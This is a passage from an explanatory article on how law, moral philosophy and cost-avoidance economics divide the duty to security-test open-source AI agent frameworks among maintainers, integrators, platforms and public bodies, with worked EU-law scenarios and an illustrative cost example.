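| Product Liability Directive | Owes nothing | Is liable for defects, but not for the leak itself | Has the same liability |
| Data protection law | Owes nothing | Owes nothing for data it never handles | Must secure the data and test its protection |

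For the installed version, the start-up would have had to exercise due diligence on the scaffold. If nobody had reported the flaw, searching a vulnerability database would not have revealed it, but an ordinary test for SQL injection probably would have. Once the start-up learns of the attack, it has to warn the authorities within 24 hours, inform affected users and fix its product. As a small company, it can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. It must also tell the university about the flaw if the university still maintains the scaffold. The university has no legal duty to repair the flaw unless it has made a separate commitment.

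Ana's best claim is under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. The shop decides why and how to use her data, so it must protect that data and normally report the leak to the data protection authority within 72 hours. She can claim compensation, including for distress, if the leak happened because the shop broke the rules. A leak alone doesn't prove that it did, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that the company responsible for the data has to prove its security was appropriate. A shop without test records would find that hard to prove.

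With the online service, the start-up handles Ana's data on the shop's behalf and shares the duty to protect it. The law specifically mentions regular tests of security measures, so the start-up must test even though the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply. Ana might be able to claim against both companies.

With the installed version, she may have a claim only against the shop, which didn't write the code and may not have been able to inspect it. The shop could try to recover its costs from the start-up, but their contract may limit how much. Ana could also sue the start-up or the university for negligence under national law, but she would have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care. That would be especially hard against a university that gave away a prototype and warned people not to use it in production.

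If the attacker had taken the shop's sales figures instead of Ana's conversation, data protection law wouldn't apply, because the figures aren't personal data. The Product Liability Directive wouldn't help a business either. The shop would have to rely mainly on its contract with the start-up, so before buying the agent it would need to ask for test results and a promise to pay if the tests missed something.

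## Arguments about who should do the testing

Laws can assign a duty to test, but people still disagree about who ought to have it. Scholars, officials and developers have argued for upstream maintainers, integrators, the large platforms that distribute and host software, and public bodies or shared funds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against confusing responsibility with liability, which mostly concerns who must compensate the victims of harm. The best party to test a scaffold may not be the best one to pay for the testing or for any damage the scaffold causes.

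### The problem of many hands

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computing makes it hard to hold anyone to account because so many people contribute to each system. After an accident, "it may not be obvious who is to blame". She and three co-authors revisited the argument in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which explains that the problem arises at four levels. Within a company, no one person makes all the decisions. Separate groups write separate parts, often with code from outside. Programs depend on other programs, which may be unreliable. A fault may lie in the hardware, the software or the connection between them.

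Agents built on borrowed scaffolds have at least the first three of these problems. After an attack like the one on LangGraph's saved memory, the framework's maintainers and the integrator could each blame the other.

Nissenbaum did not conclude that nobody is to blame. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through reused components as a solvable technical problem. They also observe that fewer bugs count as unavoidable as tools improve, so a once-excusable mistake can become negligence when an easy test would find it. By that standard, SQL injection in a new framework is hard to excuse.

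Better records would help establish responsibility. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which companies keep few records of who did what and each can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) finds that accountability is diluted in this way both within and between organisations. According to a review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship website, the problem has already led to arguments for strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, and for making a whole enterprise liable. Under these approaches, a court doesn't have to identify the careless employee, but when several companies are involved, it still has to decide which should pay.

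### What developers say about their own part

Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022). The engineers readily acknowledged that AI systems can cause harm, but almost always thought someone else should deal with the harm. One compared his work to making a machine that makes pipes. He said he didn't know how he could prevent the harm if a customer used the machine to make gun barrels, "because I didn't make the gun".

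Another engineer had built translation demos and benchmarks from open-source components and published them. He didn't take full responsibility for the framework, because other people had written it. He also didn't think it was his job to correct biased translations, since the next engineer would know about bias. In his view, "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Researchers who build prototypes are in much the same position. A participant at a university said that conferences didn't ask what ethical steps he had taken: "Usually they just want to see your result."

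Engineers closer to the customer also passed responsibility to others. A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with the users. He distrusted the company that owned the platform his product ran on, but used the platform anyway.

Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, which means dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how they work. It makes large programs manageable, but it also encourages developers to see the consequences as the responsibility of whoever works on another part. The interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, and they focused more on ethical harms in general than on security tests. Still, the maintainers of Langflow and LlamaIndex gave similar reasons when they left security to the people who deploy their software.

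### The cheapest cost avoider

One way to choose among the candidates is to ask who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The Federalist Society's *best cost avoider* traces this idea to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's book *The Costs of Accidents*. If the law makes the party with the lowest prevention cost pay for accidents, that party has a reason to prevent them, and nobody else wastes money on the same precaution.

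The idea works best when one party's care makes the other's unnecessary. Feldman and Frost, in *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort*, assume exactly this: if anyone takes precautions, there is no accident. In the more general model that Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, describe, one party spends *x* on care, the other spends *y*, and the aim is to minimise

*L*(*x*, *y*) + *x* + *y*,

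where *L* is the expected loss from accidents. If the two kinds of care are perfect substitutes, the best solution has only one party spending anything. A flaw in a framework's own code is often like this, because whoever finds it can report it, and one repair then protects everyone who installs it.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the argument. Suppose 100 integrators use the same framework.

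- A flaw in the framework causes each integrator an expected loss of €10,000, say a 2% chance of losing €500,000. The maintainer can find and fix it with a test that costs €20,000. An integrator would have to spend €30,000 on a similar test, because its staff would first have to learn the code.
- Each integrator also has a risk that only its own deployment reveals, such as a refund tool that pays the wrong customer. The expected loss is €15,000 each, and a test that prevents it costs €4,000. The maintainer can't do this test at any price without the integrator's customer records.

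If every test works perfectly, the totals are:

| Who tests | Cost of tests | Expected losses that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | €2,500,000 | €2,500,000 |
| Maintainer tests the framework | €20,000 | €1,500,000 | €1,520,000 |
| Integrators test their own deployments | €400,000 | €1,000,000 | €1,400,000 |
| Every integrator tests both | €3,400,000 | €0 | €3,400,000 |
| Maintainer tests the framework, integrators test their deployments | €420,000 | €0 | €420,000 |

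Having every integrator test everything costs more than not testing at all. The waste comes from repeating the framework test 100 times. If a single integrator tested the framework and the maintainer fixed the flaw for everyone, the total would be only €10,000 above the best result, plus the cost of the fix.

But nobody in this example has a good financial reason to test the framework. The maintainer would spend €20,000 to prevent losses that fall on other people, and an integrator would spend €30,000 to avoid a loss of €10,000. Integrators do have a financial reason to test their own deployments, as long as they bear the losses. If four-fifths of the loss falls on their customers, an integrator would spend €4,000 on that test to save only €3,000, so it has no financial reason to run it.

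Liability law might not correct this. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that when two parties can't see each other's costs, neither knows which of them a court will later call the cheapest cost avoider. Each also benefits from the other's care, so both do too little. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this result "the tragedy of common safety".

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa report that later scholarship distinguishes the party best placed to weigh the costs and benefits of prevention from the party best placed to act, and that the test in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) looks for the first. These may be different parties, since an integrator knows what its customers' data is worth, but the maintainer may be able to make the repair more cheaply.

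### Upstream maintainers

The case for testing upstream is that maintainers know their code and one repair can protect every product that imports it. A post in the law and security publication Lawfare applies Calabresi's idea of the "cheapest cost avoider" to the people who write software. It compares them with users, who can't really take adequate precautions themselves. With agents, however, both the maintainer and the integrator write software, so the comparison doesn't show which of them should do the testing.

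In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi (2025) argues that people who donate code should be liable for harm it causes, by analogy with the law on tainted food and donated blood. A free product can injure people as badly as one they paid for. Choi calls it impractical to make commercial vendors inspect every open-source package they use, because this "ignores how software is built and maintained".

Many maintainers are unpaid, though, and a graduate student who risks a lawsuit may simply not publish the code. Other researchers would then find it harder to check the results. Companies could still rebuild the method from the paper, as LangChain's contributors did with PAL, but there would be no shared code to test. Another Lawfare article reports that most people in the debate think open-source developers should bear no legal responsibility for their software, although it questions that view. Choi also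 recognises that the law is hard to enforce against contributors who are scattered, anonymous and not in business.

A duty to test that grows with a project's use would answer part of this objection. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one research prototype in 100 attracts 100 integrators and the others attract none. Testing all 100 prototypes at publication would cost €2,000,000 and prevent losses of €1,000,000. Testing only the one that becomes popular, once it does, would cost €20,000. But early adopters would go unprotected, and the researchers may have moved on by the time testing is due.

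Some precautions take little effort. One team in Widder and Nafus's study removed parts of its toolkit that would have made it easy to turn face detection into a system for identifying people. Determined users could still build one, but it took more work. Researchers releasing an agent prototype could similarly ship it with code execution switched off. Some upstream maintainers, such as IBM and Microsoft, are also large companies that can afford safety testing.

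### Integrators

In 2023, the US government's cybersecurity strategy proposed making companies liable for insecure software. On Tidelift's *open source cybersecurity risk* page, a senior White House official says liability should go "where it will do the most good", meaning to the company that builds and sells the product. The official said that company must not pass the responsibility to an unfunded two-person project. Tidelift sells information about open-source packages to such companies, so it has an interest in this view, but others share it. Tobie Langel argued in a talk that liability belongs in the contract between software providers and their customers, not between maintainers and the people who use their code.

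Integrators choose the scaffold, decide what the agent can access and collect the revenue. *Driving Software Recalls* (2023), from the Atlantic Council research group DFRLab, recommends that they learn from manufacturers that recall faulty products. Integrators would select components more carefully and track where they used each one, so they could find and replace a flawed part quickly.

Maintainers are also not suppliers in the ordinary sense. In *Unsolved Security*, Mitchell (2023) describes a normal supply chain as a series of deals between buyers and sellers, who can go to court if a deal fails. He suspects that much talk of "open source supply chains" is wishful thinking. An integrator that downloads a free scaffold has bought nothing, so it has no deal to enforce.

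A small company can't realistically be expected, however, to inspect every package it installs or to see everything that affects its product. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call this limit the "accountability horizon". A company usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom they deal with, but little about anyone further away. Makers of AI services can't foresee all the uses of their products, and their customers can't see how the makers built them. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often nobody knows enough about both how a service was built and how it is used to assess the risks reliably. They also warn that if the law makes customers answer for systems they can't examine, the customers may just pretend to comply.

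They were writing mainly about AI services that run on the provider's computers. With an open-source scaffold, the integrator can at least read the code, but the maintainer may know even less about its users, because anyone can download it anonymously. One company in Widder and Nafus's study offered its framework both as open source and as a download that required an email address. An employee preferred the second because it let the company stay in touch with its customers. A maintainer could also use the email addresses to warn users about a flaw.

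Integrators can reply that they should not be expected to read every line of code, and that testing the finished agent and limiting its permissions is a more manageable duty. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. It would also hold suppliers accountable, without reducing the duties of the company that uses the AI. A supplier may know of a risk and keep it confidential, be unaware of the risk, or supply a part that becomes dangerous only when combined with others. An integrator's own tests are most useful in the last case.

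### Distributors and large platforms

Package registries, code-hosting sites and cloud companies handle thousands of agents and frameworks, so they can spot the same flaw in many products. The largest also have the money and staff to test. Cobbe and colleagues argue that Amazon, Microsoft and Google deserve particular attention because so many other companies depend on them, though they don't propose that platforms test everything. They also criticise providers that keep control over how customers use a service while denying responsibility for the consequences.

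In the example with 100 integrators, a cloud company that hosted 40 of them and bore their losses would save €400,000 by spending €20,000 of its own money on the framework test. If its terms of service leave those losses with its customers, it saves nothing. Platforms may therefore be the cheapest testers but still not test unless someone makes them pay for failures.

The platforms that host scaffolds also differ in their resources. Microsoft owns GitHub and the npm registry, but a non-profit foundation runs PyPI. No platform can tell from a scaffold's code whether a particular shop's refund rules are correct.

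Many people would also be uneasy about giving these companies more power. A platform that can block an unsafe agent can also block a competitor's, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon all sell agents or tools for building them. Cobbe and colleagues say large providers can already control smaller firms' access to the market, and cite research on companies that used their technical interfaces to shut down other businesses, hinder research and avoid scrutiny.

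A platform could instead publish its test results, let maintainers dispute them, and leave the decision to integrators. That would limit the platform's power, although a bad rating from the main registry could do nearly as much damage as a ban. Defenders of testing by platforms can also argue that platforms are already gatekeepers, so a duty to test would at least attach some responsibility to that power.

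### Public bodies and shared funds

When a test would benefit 100 companies but none will pay for it alone, the usual remedy is to share the cost. *Tragedy of the Digital Commons* (Sharma, 2023) treats open-source software as a public good that suffers from free riders, poor information and costs that fall on the public, and considers how government could coordinate a response. On this view, companies that use a popular framework shouldn't each have to pay for their own security test, just as drivers shouldn't each have to hire an engineer to inspect a bridge.

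Public rules may also work better than lawsuits. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa find that fines avoid the tragedy of common safety because a company pays for breaking the rule even if no accident follows, so it gains nothing by waiting for others to act. But their model assumes an ideal regulator, and they acknowledge that it leaves out problems such as an industry gaining influence over its regulator.

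Public bodies are often slow. The EU, for example, had still not set up its voluntary programme for checking open-source software by September 2026. Frameworks such as Langflow change within months, so an official report on one version could be out of date before publication.

Officials could instead pay maintainers or outside specialists to run the tests, and concentrate on rules that stay valid from one version to the next. One such rule, "No administrator access without a login", would have covered Langflow's most persistent problem. Shen and colleagues want governments and industry groups to write standards that define what security means for each of the main uses of agents. They also suggest that developers replace general tools, such as one that runs any code, with narrower ones that are easier to control.

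A fund would also have to know which projects deserve its money. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) observes that researchers have documented few of the actual relationships between organisations in AI supply chains. Download counts would help identify popular packages, but they would miss a prototype that companies copied or rebuilt.

### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement depends on whether testers can find a flaw without knowing how people will use the software. They can find some flaws, such as LangGraph's SQL injection, from the code alone, but not others. The dispute is harder to settle when the two sides' precautions only work together, as with a payment check that needs both the framework's support and the shop's rules. Neither side is then the single cheapest cost avoider, and both have to act.

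Cobbe and colleagues also point out that different people may have tested the components against different kinds of attacker, so their results don't amount to a test of the whole system. People who think most serious failures arise from combining components will tend to favour testing by integrators, while those who think most are ordinary coding mistakes will tend to favour maintainers or a shared fund.

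People also disagree about whether a "research only" label transfers the duty to test to users. Cooper and colleagues distinguish between the makers' duty to state a component's proper limits and the users' duty to check that it suits their purpose. A clear label fulfils part of the makers' duty and gives users notice of theirs. It seems fair to expect a company that reads "not for production" to do its own tests before selling the product.

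The research-prototype label is weaker if the publisher's conduct contradicts it. For example, in its launch post for AutoGen Studio, Microsoft explained how to deploy a finished workflow. Brown (2023) argues in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that how a developer releases a system should influence who has which duties. On that approach, a student who posts code with a paper would have much lighter duties than a company that promotes its prototype to business customers. The label also can't excuse a maintainer for hiding a known flaw, because the maintainer can mention a danger more easily than a reader can test for it.

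Finally, the positions differ on who can pay, but the payer doesn't have to be the tester. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa discuss a rule under which a party that takes precautions can recover some of the cost from others who benefit. Under such a rule, integrators could pay for maintainers or outside specialists to test agents. Widder and Nafus likewise suggest strengthening the links between companies through contracts and customers who ask suppliers harder questions, though volunteers may need to be paid to answer them.

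In the example, the framework test would cost each of the 100 integrators €200. Some would refuse to contribute, since they would benefit from the repair anyway. But any three of them would still gain by paying for the test themselves, because each would spend about €6,700 to avoid a loss of €10,000. They would first have to find one another, and the maintainer would have to accept their report and fix the flaw. A registry or public body could help them find one another by publishing which companies depend on a framework, if the companies were willing to say.
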